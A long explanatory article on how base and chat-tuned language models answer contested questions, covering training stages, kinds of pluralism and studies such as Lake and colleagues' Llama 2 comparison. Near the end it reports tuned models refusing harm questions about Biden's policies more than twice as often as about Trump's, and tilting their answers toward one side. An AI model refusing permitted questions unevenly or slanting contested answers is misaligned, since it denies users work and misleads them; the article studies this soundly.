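# How base models and chat-tuned models write about several sides of an issue

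## Base models, chat-tuned models and two meanings of covering several sides

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it has a passage. Developers first train the network on an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other documents, which is called pretraining. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they train the same network further to follow instructions and converse. This produces a chat-tuned model, which papers also call an "instruct" or "aligned" model and which is the kind used in products such as ChatGPT.

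Base models and chat-tuned models differ in how they answer contested questions, meaning those on which informed people give and defend different answers. If someone asks a base model such a question ten times, it will usually take one side in each answer, but not always the same side. A chat-tuned model will usually lay out several sides in one answer and commit to none. This balance might be little more than a format learned in post-training, or it might draw on knowledge of the disagreement already present in the base model. In either case, post-training could still narrow the range of positions that appear.

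### What each stage of training adds

Pretraining trains a network only to predict the next token in a document from the text before it. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert says the training text usually amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and he gives an example of the resulting behavior. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a chat-tuned model, responded in a full sentence, as if the fragment were a question, and added Bush's dates in office.

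In pretraining, the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network keeps its average penalty lowest by matching the proportions in the text. If sixty in a hundred writers favour a measure in otherwise identical passages, the best prediction gives "favour" a probability of 0.6. In *Position*, a paper on pluralism in AI systems, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) take this as a reason to expect base models to reproduce roughly the spread of opinion among internet users. The match is only rough because the surrounding text often hints at which side is coming.

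In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect requests, pair each with the answer they want, and train the network to reproduce that answer token by token. The penalty is the same negative logarithm, summed over the tokens of the wanted answer, so the network still learns to match proportions, but now those of the demonstration set. If nearly every demonstration on a controversial subject weighs two sides, one would expect nearly every answer to do so too.

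Preference training works from comparisons. Annotators, or another model standing in for them, see two answers to one request and mark the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives an answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). They choose the scores so that the probability of answer y₁ beating answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then adjust the language model to maximise

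E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective directly on the marked pairs, without a separate reward model. No term in the formula requires the model to match the proportions of any population.

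The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned score with a check a program can run, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. No such check exists for most contested questions, so this stage probably has only an indirect effect on how models answer them. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning.

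The label "base" is less clear-cut than this account suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole training pipeline, with data and checkpoints released from every stage. For the larger of the two models, pretraining in the broad sense took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The 47 days included a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, to which the team added instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The base model had therefore already been trained on assistant-style text. Some of the balanced form may come from this stage, and a comparison of recent base and tuned models would miss it.

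### How one question reaches each model

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the example question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" A researcher can give this to a base model as an unfinished sentence, such as "On balance, expanding the city's car-free streets would be". That wording pushes hard toward a verdict. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) instead used a question-and-answer layout, with the question under the heading "Query" and nothing after the heading "Answer". The base model continues the page, and what it writes depends on the sort of document the page resembles. Sometimes it doesn't answer the question, as in one sample printed in the paper, which is a fragment of machine-readable data.

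A chat-tuned model receives the same words inside a template. Special tokens mark where the user's message begins and ends, and often another marks the start of the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. If a programmer leaves out the marker that starts the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were tuned from the same base model but use different markers, and either model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

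Comparing the two models therefore means changing both the weights and the text around the question, and the text alone can have a large effect. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how developers obtain a rudimentary assistant from a base model by placing the request in a transcript between a user and a helpful assistant, in one case after fourteen earlier conversations. Using the same layout for both models does not fully solve the problem, because the layout is then unfamiliar to one of them. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tried their tuned models with the base layout and two chat-style ones, and reported whichever did best.

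### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether either model "covers several sides" depends on the standard. In the 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question x is its Overton window, W(x), a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model shows Overton pluralism if its response to x contains or synthesises everything in W(x). For the car-free streets, a single answer might have to include broad expansion, expansion with exemptions and no expansion.

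A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a group of people if, across many answers, it gives each response as often as the group does. If half of the residents want broad expansion, about half of the model's answers should argue for it, and any single answer can be one-sided. A model has steerable pluralism if its response follows faithfully from a perspective the user names, such as the interests of people with limited mobility.

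Each of these has drawbacks. An Overton window drawn too wide produces false balance. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and nobody has settled which population a general-purpose assistant ought to match. Sorensen and colleagues also note that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. A model that gives the same complete survey of opinion every time can't match a population's proportions, because its answers don't vary.

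They suspected that post-training reduces distributional pluralism, and tested this on multiple-choice opinion questions with national survey results. They compared the models' answers with people's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of Americans rose from 0.36 before tuning to 0.52 after it. It rose for almost every other pair of models too. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality test, where the team could not confirm that the tuned version was made from the base version. A model can't lay out several sides in a multiple-choice answer, so this test could detect a loss of distributional pluralism but not a gain in Overton pluralism.

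Chat tuning may also make models harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* tested how well models pick up a pattern, such as one person's opinions, from examples in the prompt, which is a narrower ability than arguing a named position on request. In 76 comparisons of a base model with its tuned version, the tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 and significantly more accurate in 7.

### An invented example in numbers

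The figures in this example are invented. Suppose researchers draw 100 samples from each model on the car-free streets question and sort them into the four classes Lake and colleagues used: yes, no, both, and other. "Other" covers responses that are off-topic or don't answer the question.

| | Base model (invented) | Chat-tuned model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 3 |
| No | 40 | 2 |
| Both | 5 | 95 |
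| Off-topic | 5 | 0 |
| Entropy of stances | 1.46 bits | 0.33 bits |

If the "both" answers are taken at face value, the tuned model does far better on the Overton standard, with 95 answers that present the two sides against the base model's 5. But its answers are less varied, as the entropy values in the last row show. Entropy measures how evenly the samples spread over the classes, by the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each class. It is 0 when every sample falls in one class and 2 bits when four classes are equally common. The base model's entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.05 × 4.32, or 1.46 bits, and the tuned model's is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.03 × 5.06 + 0.02 × 5.64, or 0.33 bits.

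Distributional pluralism can only be judged against a population, so low entropy alone does not show that a model lacks it. Suppose 55 percent of the residents (also invented) say yes and 45 percent say no. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the residents', is 0.10 for the base model and 0.95 for the tuned one, where 1 would mean no overlap. Tuning has therefore reduced distributional pluralism in this example. But a base model that gave 40 yes and 50 no would also have an entropy of 1.46 bits, while getting the majority wrong. The five off-topic samples also inflate that figure, which drops to 1.24 without them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that high entropy in general may reflect either genuine disagreement or unsupported uncertainty, and that concentrated answers are appropriate where the population agrees.

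Real counts change in the same direction as the invented ones, but on a coarser scale, because Lake and colleagues drew only five samples per question. With five samples and four classes, the entropy can take only six values.

### Two explanations for the balance

One explanation of the 95 balanced answers is that post-training teaches the network to write them. On this account, the people who write demonstrations and mark preferences favour answers that name the sides, give reasons for each and decline to choose, and the network learns to answer this way whenever a topic looks controversial. If this were the full explanation, the network should write such answers even on topics where the pretraining text contains no serious disagreement, and the sides it presents should often be stock ones.

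The other explanation is that post-training draws on what the network already learned from conflicting text about how positions disagree. Pretraining data contains many people contradicting each other, quoting their opponents and replying. Marks and colleagues argue that predicting how a web forum discussion continues requires a model of its participants, including their goals and dispositions. A network that can continue both sides of an argument has presumably learned which claims go together and which objections answer which claims, so post-training would only have to bring these together in one answer. This idea is related to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. As Lambert quotes it, a model learns almost everything in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used". If this explanation is right, the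 positions in a single tuned answer should already appear across the base model's samples, and a suitable prompt should get a balanced answer from the base model without changing its weights.

In preference training, a mild but consistent preference among annotators could turn a rare kind of answer into the standard one without teaching the model anything new. The objective with the β term has a known optimum, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose, to simplify, that training starts directly from the invented base model and that "both" answers all score higher than the rest by the same margin. Raising their share from 5 in 100 to 95 in 100 multiplies their odds by 361, which requires a margin of 5.9β. If β is 0.1, the margin is 0.59, which by the formula for comparisons corresponds to annotators preferring the balanced answer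 about 64 percent of the time. Actual training may not reach the optimum, and the calculation assumes that the base model already wrote some balanced answers.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes what a network represents about a text from how it reads that representation out into an answer. Laubrock had six base models and their tuned versions judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers made poor use of this information, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Both tasks have right answers, so the results do not transfer directly to contested questions, but they suggest that a change in readout alone can greatly affect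 a model's answers.

The two explanations are compatible. Post-training may well supply the form of an answer while pretraining supplies its content. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to distinguish an answer's form, the range of positions in it, and how often each position appears.

An answer can easily look balanced while leaving out many of the views people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans how well the answers of eight chat-tuned models represented their views on 60 questions. They grouped the participants by opinion and counted a viewpoint as covered when the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. On gun control they found six viewpoints. An answer that reflected only the call for stricter laws and a mixed position would look balanced but cover just two of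 the six, a score of 0.33. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 over all questions, and even their pooled answers reached only 0.69. The models that other raters had judged more politically neutral tended, if anything, to cover fewer viewpoints, although that comparison used seven models and 15 questions.

A single answer can't show how often each position appears. In the invented example, almost every answer from the tuned model includes the case for car-free streets as one of two sides, but only 3 samples conclude in its favor, down from 50 with the base model. A resident who asks once is probably better served by the tuned model. If a thousand residents each asked the base model, though, the answers they received would together come close to the city's actual division of opinion.

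## The same contested questions put to both models

The four stance classes in the invented example come from Lake and colleagues, who put real questions to two models. The base model was Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the tuned one was Llama 2 Chat, of the same size. The researchers also tested a middle case, the base model with instructions and three sample exchanges in its prompt. These in-context examples change what the model writes without changing its weights.

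Most of the questions came from ConflictingQA, a set of 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, such as "Is the gender wage gap a myth?" and "Were there dinosaurs on Noah's Ark?" A second set, LIMA-OE, had 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is or how to manage one's time better. The team drew five answers to each question from each model, for a total of 2,170 answers per model on ConflictingQA.

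The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probability of each token and rescales the results, making likely tokens even more likely. A base model that opens with "Yes" 60 percent of the time and "No" 40 percent at a temperature of 1 would open with "Yes" about 69 percent of the time and "No" about 31 percent at 0.5. The experiment therefore probably understates how varied the base model's answers are.

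### From one side per answer to both

GPT-4, a chat-tuned model from OpenAI, labeled every answer to the contested questions "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Lake and colleagues published the counts as a bar chart without printing the numbers, but the chart clearly shows that most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no" and relatively few were "both", while most of the chat model's answers were "both".

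The chat model's answers were also much more consistent from one sample to the next. With five samples, entropy can take six values, ranging from 0 bits when all five answers agree to 1.92 bits when two answers fall in one class and one in each of the others. A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The chat model's entropy values were toward the low end of this range, while the base model's were more spread out. Adding examples to the base model's prompt made its answers more consistent.

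With only five samples per question, though, a base model that said yes 80 percent of the time would still give five identical answers to about a third of the questions by chance. Off-topic answers, as in the invented example, make the base model look less unanimous than it is. The result is good evidence that tuning made the stances more uniform, but it is a poor measure of how much.

Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism. The claim about Overton pluralism depends on the questions having a range of reasonable answers, and some of them didn't. For example, there is no serious dispute about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The chat model's answer to whether the entropy of the universe always increases looks balanced but mostly contradicts itself. The model first wrote that entropy does always increase, then qualified this for systems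 that exchange energy with their surroundings, and then concluded that it does not necessarily increase.

Questions like these could help distinguish the two explanations for the balance, because only a learned format would make "both" answers as common on them as on the wage gap. But the published counts combine all 434 questions.

### Similar words and longer answers

The team also measured how similar the wording of a model's five answers to one question was. They reduced each answer to its set of word stems, leaving out common words such as "the", and compared the sets in pairs. Each pair's score is its Jaccard similarity, the number of stems the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If one answer reduces to "Pluto", "dwarf" and "planet" and another to "Pluto", "planet", "orbit" and "sun", they share two stems out of five and score 0.4. The average over all pairs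 is the model's self-similarity.

On the contested questions, it rose from 0.17 for the Llama 2 base model to 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat. Average length rose far more, from 37 words to 412. The appendix gives the same measures for a second model family, Mistral 7B, and the main results include GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned OpenAI model without a public base version.

| Model, on the 434 contested questions | Average words | Self-similarity |
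|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 37 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 base with examples | 203 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 0.36 |
| Mistral base | 103 | 0.17 |
| Mistral base with examples | 186 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Instruct | 178 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 |

Longer answers can share more words simply because of their length. Suppose that 300 stems are relevant to a question and that each answer contains n of them, chosen at random. Two answers then share about n²/300 stems, and their similarity is roughly n/(600 − n). The similarity is 0.03 with 20 stems, which is plausible for a 37-word answer, and 0.33 with 150 stems. The stems in real answers are not chosen at random and the figure of 300 is invented, but length alone could produce a rise as large as the one in the Llama figures.

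The other rows suggest that length is only part of the explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote less than a quarter as many words as Llama 2 Chat and still repeated itself more. The Mistral rows come closest to a comparison at equal length. The base model with examples averaged 186 words and had a self-similarity of 0.24, while the tuned model averaged 178 words and had a self-similarity of 0.35. Self-similarity rose by 0.18 in total between the bare base model and the tuned one. Of that rise, 0.07 appeared once the base model had examples and wrote longer answers, and 0.11 remained. (The two Mistral models have different version numbers, 0.1 and 0.2, so they may not be an exact pair.) On the 50 open-ended questions, the same comparison showed almost no gap, 0.27 against 0.29. It seems that tuning makes answers to contested questions more alike for some reason beyond length, but that this doesn't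 hold for every kind of question.

Similar wording is also weak evidence that two answers share an opinion, and the stance labels are better evidence. Two answers on opposite sides of the wage gap debate will both contain "women", "earn", "occupation" and "hours", while two that argue the same side from different evidence may have few words in common.

### Whether the long answer contains the short ones

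A drop in variety could mean that tuning removed useful content, or that it removed poor content and combined the rest into a single answer. To find out which, Lake and colleagues compared one answer from the chat model with five from the base model. They measured how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer already covered.

The team measured coverage in two ways. The first was the same overlap of word stems, this time between the two models' answers. The second was a GPT-4 rating of each base answer, from 1 if all its information was missing from the chat model's answer to 5 if the chat model's answer made it redundant. GPT-4 also rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. If tuning had discarded useful material, some base answers should have scored high on helpfulness and low on coverage, but the team found few that did. Base answers that contained something new tended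 to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to repeat the chat model's answer.

In a conference poster, Lake and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what medicine to take for a cold. Of the base model's five answers, one recommended acetaminophen or ibuprofen, one recommended a hot bath, fluids and rest, one warned against antibiotics, one explained how drugs are classified, and one was the fragment of machine-readable data. A single answer from the chat model included pain relievers, fluids, rest and the warning about antibiotics, and added several remedies that none of the five had mentioned. The team concludes from this evidence that the loss of diversity comes mostly from quality control and from combining several answers into one.

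This is convincing for colds, because a list can include rest, fluids and painkillers without changing the advice about any of them. But yes and no answers to the same question contradict each other, so an answer that includes both has to report them as views people hold. The reader then gets a description of each position instead of an argument for one.

The coverage scores can't measure that change. Under the rating prompt, GPT-4 had to ignore tone, relevance and factual accuracy and judge only whether the second answer added new information. If a base model argues that the wage gap is a myth, and the chat model gives that view one sentence and then rebuts it for three paragraphs, the base answer's main claim doesn't count as new information because the chat answer already includes it.

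The published coverage results are for the 50 open-ended questions. For the contested questions, the appendix reports only how much the word stems in the base model's answers overlap with those in the chat model's. The overlap averaged 0.04 across the base model's answers and 0.11 for the closest answer in each set of five. These scores would be low even if the chat model had left nothing out. When one answer has 20 stems and the other has 150, the similarity can't exceed 20/150, or 0.13, even if every word of the short answer appears in the long one. This limit also weakens the word-overlap half of the main result, because a longer base answer can reach a higher overlap score and is also likely to seem more helpful.

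The claim that tuning combines the base model's answers into one rests on GPT-4's ratings for 50 questions, most of which ask for information or advice. The stance counts on ConflictingQA are consistent with this claim, since an answer labeled "both" mentions a yes and a no, but they don't show that the reasons given for each side survived. Lake and colleagues report no evidence that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn against taking this as a sign that tuned models will handle diverse viewpoints well where the stakes are high. They also note that a comparison with the base model can't detect perspectives the base model lacks.

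A direct test on contested questions would list the arguments in a base model's samples, then check how many appear in the tuned model's answer and how much weight they get. The automated version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' viewpoint-coverage score could do part of this. It closely matches the judgments of their human participants, although they built it to compare tuned models with each other.

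### Little room for two sides

Answer length affects the stance counts more than it affects the wording. A 37-word answer has little room to set out two positions with reasons, while a 412-word one has plenty, so the base model may "take one side" mainly because it stops early.

A short answer can still be two-sided. "Economists disagree: the raw gap is real, but much of it disappears after adjusting for occupation and hours" has 18 words. The base model's answer about the entropy of the universe included both a "No" and a "does increase" in about fifty words. So the base model could have written brief two-sided answers, but it mostly didn't. However, the published averages don't show how the stance labels varied with length, and the base model's longer answers might well have been labeled "both" much more often than its short ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned model that averaged only 98 words,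 would have been a useful check, but the stance counts cover only the Llama models.

Later work on tuned models has controlled length through the prompt. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study in which people rated AI answers on 20 political issues, requested 150 words for both default answers and one-sided arguments, so differences in the ratings are unlikely to come from differences in length. A base model won't reliably follow such a request. Researchers could instead compare only answers of similar length from the two models, or put examples of a fixed length in the base model's prompt. Cutting the long answers off at 37 words would work badly, because many balanced answers don't reach the second side until later.

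Even if length accounted for most of the shift, readers would still encounter it, but the explanation for it would change. If annotators simply like long, thorough answers and have no particular view about balance, training on their preferences would lengthen the answers, and a 400-word answer to a contested question will probably mention the other side at some point. The balanced form could then be largely a by-product of a preference for length. Lake and colleagues' data fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea that annotators rewarded balance itself.

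### The judge and its labels

GPT-4 assigned the stances and rated both helpfulness and coverage. Lake and colleagues checked a small number of the quality ratings and generally agreed with the order. They acknowledge that language models have known biases as judges, and argue that these shouldn't affect the results because the systems being ranked were similar and the procedure was fixed. But a base model and a chat model are not very similar. GPT-4 had much the same kind of training as the chat model, and if it rates answers in that style more highly, the bias will favor the chat model every time.

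This matters most for the claim that tuning removed only unhelpful material. The base model's answers to the contested questions averaged 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the chat model's averaged 4.78. A blunt one-line verdict will score poorly on a scale that rewards fully aiding the user, even if the verdict is reasonable and some readers would want to hear it. For example, the base model's entire reply to a question about Pluto was "Pluto is NOT a planet", which agrees with the official definition. If GPT-4 rates such answers as unhelpful because they are bare, then the finding that nothing helpful was lost follows partly from how GPT-4 scores helpfulness.

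The "both" label is also very broad, since it applies to any answer with information from the positive and the negative perspective, in whatever proportion. *IssueBench* (2025), a benchmark for political slant in writing assistance, uses a five-point scale instead. A text that presents only one side scores 1, a text that gives about 90 percent of its attention to that side and briefly mentions the other scores 2, and roughly balanced texts have a separate score. An answer that IssueBench would score as 2 could count as "both" in Lake and colleagues' data, so their figures show that the chat model usually mentions two sides but not how evenly it treats them. The IssueBench researchers also chose their judge by comparing 13 language models, each with 8 versions of the instructions, against 500 annotated responses. Lake and colleagues report no such check for their stance labels.

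### Neutral labels in newer models

Llama 2 is an old, small model, and Lake and colleagues caution that larger models, or models with more post-training data, may behave differently. Nobody appears to have repeated their full design, with written answers and stance labels for matched pairs, on much larger or newer models.

For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by politicians from the ruling and opposition blocs of 23 countries. They asked models to identify the stance in a post and then label their own stance (support, oppose, neutral or not sure). Each model answered five wordings of the second question, such as whether it agreed with the post or supported it. For three model families, they compared the base model with its tuned version.

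| | Neutral labels, base → tuned | Agreement across wordings, base → tuned | Agreement without neutral and "not sure", base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

Neutral labels became more common in all three families. This finding complements the 2024 results because each answer is a label from a fixed list, so answer length can't explain the difference. Osman and colleagues suggest that the increase may reflect developers' efforts to make their models politically neutral.

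This shift is much smaller than the one in the written answers. Even after tuning, about 78 percent or more of each model's labels were not neutral, whereas most of Llama 2 Chat's written answers covered both sides. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison. A model can label itself neutral without describing either side, while a written answer that covers both may describe them at length. The posts are also partisan statements, often with a particular claim to accept or reject. But the gap fits the idea that much of the balance comes from the essay form and disappears when the model isn't writing an essay.

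Tuning lowered Gemma's agreement across the five wordings by more than 11 points, but agreement hardly changed when the team left out the neutral and "not sure" labels. So most of the new inconsistency came from the model labeling itself neutral on a post under one wording and taking a side under another. In the study's wider comparison of nine models, few neutral or uncertain responses stayed the same across all the ways of asking. If neutrality were a settled attitude toward a topic, one would expect these responses to be more consistent.

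The test gives limited evidence about base models. The team took each model's most probable output (a temperature of 0), so the figures describe one answer per prompt, not the range of answers a base model would give over many tries. The Llama base model also never chose a neutral label, which is a little suspicious. A model not trained to follow instructions may choose among listed labels for reasons that have little to do with their meaning, such as their order.

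### More balance and more tilt

A model can mention both sides more often and still lean further toward one of them. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Hidden Persuaders*, where they had models vote in the 2024 US presidential election. They told each model 100 times to vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump and to reply with one of the names in a fixed format. The tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen1.5 72B voted for Biden every time. The base version of Qwen did too, but base Llama chose him 85 times and base Mixtral 47 times.

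The votes are a crude measure. All 15 of the Llama base model's votes for Trump came when his name was first in the prompt, so they may reflect the order of the names more than a preference between the candidates. Tuning might also have only exaggerated an existing lean, as a lower temperature does, and for Llama that would be enough to turn 85 votes into 100. That explanation fits Mixtral less well because its base version gave Trump a slight majority, although 53 votes in 100 is too close to even to count as a preference.

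Written answers provide the stronger evidence. Potter and colleagues asked three questions about each candidate's policies on 45 topics: what the policies were, what good they had done, and what harm they had done. They masked the candidates' names in the answers, scored the text with a program that counts positive and negative words, and subtracted Trump's score from Biden's. Averaged over the three model families, the gap in Biden's favor on the descriptive questions was 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for the tuned ones. The gap was 0.070 for the base models and 0.159 for the tuned ones on the questions about good effects, and 0.012 and 0.117 on those about harm.

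Word counts don't measure whether an answer is fair. Answers about policing or war will use darker words than answers about healthcare, whoever writes them, but both versions of a model answered the same questions, so this should affect them about equally. A bigger concern is that base models may wander off the subject. Off-topic answers would show no gap on average, so a batch with many of them would look more even-handed than it is. For this to explain the whole difference, about 31 percent of the base models' answers to the descriptive questions would have to be off the subject, which is conceivable. For the questions about harm, the figure would be 90 percent, which is hard to believe of models this large. Some of the added lean is therefore probably real, though its exact size is doubtful. Potter and colleagues could not say which part of post-training produced it.

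These results are compatible with the rise in neutral labels because the voting prompt offered no neutral option. In the invented car-free streets example, the tuned model gave 95 balanced answers out of 100. If the prompt had forced a choice, each of those 95 would have become a yes or a no. They might have split evenly or all gone the same way, and the original count of balanced answers would be 95 in either case.

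Tilt can also build up across answers that each look reasonable, so a reader who sees only one answer or refusal can't notice it. Across the 18 tuned models in their study, Potter and colleagues found refusal rates of 35.6 percent for questions about harm from Biden's policies and 16.9 percent for questions about harm from Trump's. When the models did answer, they wrote an average of about 144 words on harm from Biden's policies and 165 on harm from Trump's.

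Somewhat newer tuned models also show leanings when a prompt asks them to choose. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on controversial issues, using six neutrally worded prompts with 15 tries each. Every model run on the full set answered "pro" more often than "con", up to 78.8 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, and on 21 issues nearly all responses supported the same side. Some of this may be a general habit of agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes. Osman and colleagues suspected the same of a few of their models, one of which never opposed any political group. But this habit can't explain all the *MillStone* results, because the models disagreed with each other on many issues. For instance, only Claude Opus 4 strongly opposed school uniforms. It was also the only model that often refused to take a position when told to, doing so in more than 30 percent of its responses on 19 of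 the issues.

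## Changing the prompt instead of the weights

In the paired comparisons, base models mostly answered contested questions briefly and took one side. They may be unable to write a balanced answer, or the prompt may not have called for one. Researchers can test which is true by changing the text around the question while leaving the weights alone. The same approach works on tuned models, which may give more varied answers to a different request than to an ordinary question.

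### Three examples in place of training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known prompt of this kind, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). It is a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens that goes before every question. It opens with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, and permission to decline some controversial topics. Three sample questions and answers follow: one on types of renewable energy, one on how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one on the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open with a greeting and two use numbered lists, but none sets out two sides of a dispute.

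Lin and colleagues tried the URIAL prompt on 1,000 requests and had OpenAI's models score the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, safety and three other qualities. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with only the question in a simple layout, 3.18 with plainly worded examples and no instructions, and 4.33 with URIAL. Llama 2 Chat averaged 4.47. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than its official tuned version at 4.44.

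Lin and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training mainly selects the format of a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it after they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and it did surprisingly well in comparisons with ChatGPT.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct evidence in the models' word choices. They had Llama 2 Chat answer each request, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. On average, 77.7 percent of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. The words it ranked low were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Remember", "Thank" and "cannot", while names and facts usually matched. The two models differed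 most near the start of an answer.

These percentages understate the effect of a few changed words. In a 400-token answer, 7.8 percent is about 31 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token. At each position, the base model was also continuing text that the chat model had written. After "However, opponents of car-free streets argue that", any competent model will supply an objection, so a single changed token can bring in the whole second side. The result fits the idea that tuning supplies the form and pretraining the content, but it doesn't show that the base model would have written "However" on its own.

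Later tests of URIAL were less favorable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. On the first turn, Llama 2 7B scored 5.75 with URIAL, and its tuned version scored 7.14. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored one point below the tuned version on the first turn (7.96 against 8.96) but fell far behind on the second (5.04 against 9.03), probably because URIAL contains no follow-up questions. Adding many more good examples helped somewhat, but the gains leveled off after 10 to 30.

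Zhao and colleagues then tested each part of the prompt on Mistral 7B. Removing the written instructions made no clear difference. Sample answers without their questions scored 6.94, nearly as high as the 6.99 for full examples. Answers taken from other kinds of task, and so written in the wrong style, lowered the score to 4.13. The model therefore learns largely how an answer should look from the examples.

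The base model scored 6.52 even with no examples. Zhao and colleagues had set the temperature to 0, so that the model always took its most probable token, and added a penalty for repetition. For this model, something like an assistant's answer was already close to the most probable continuation, and random sampling had led the model away from it.

### Imitating one tuned model on contested questions

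URIAL makes a base model write like an assistant in general. Lake and colleagues built on it for a stricter test, trying to make the Llama 2 base model reproduce what Llama 2 Chat wrote about a given question. They reason that it is fair to say a model has an ability if a prompt can consistently evoke it.

The researchers gave the base model more help in steps. They started with URIAL's three example questions and human-written answers, then replaced those answers with Llama 2 Chat's. Next they replaced the questions with three from the test set, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the new question, and again used the chat model's answers. In the final version, each example also included a short summary of its answer, and the new question came with a summary of the chat model's answer to it. GPT-4 wrote the summaries.

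For each question, they drew five answers from the base model and compared them with one from the chat model, again measuring the overlap of word stems. These are the results for the 434 contested questions.

| What the base model's prompt contained | Overlap with chat model, closest of five | Overlap with chat model, average of five | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
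| Three fixed questions, human answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Three fixed questions, chat model's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Three random contested questions, chat model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Three similar contested questions, chat model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Examples plus a summary of the chat model's answer | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Two answers from Llama 2 Chat to the same contested question have an average overlap of 0.36, which Lake and colleagues use as the target. With the summaries, the base model's closest answer reached 0.31. On the 50 open-ended questions, it reached 0.33 against a target of 0.34.

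The comparison favors the base model because it uses that model's best of five attempts but the chat model's average. The base model's average on contested questions was 0.25. Much of the large first step in the table is also due to the prompted answers being longer.

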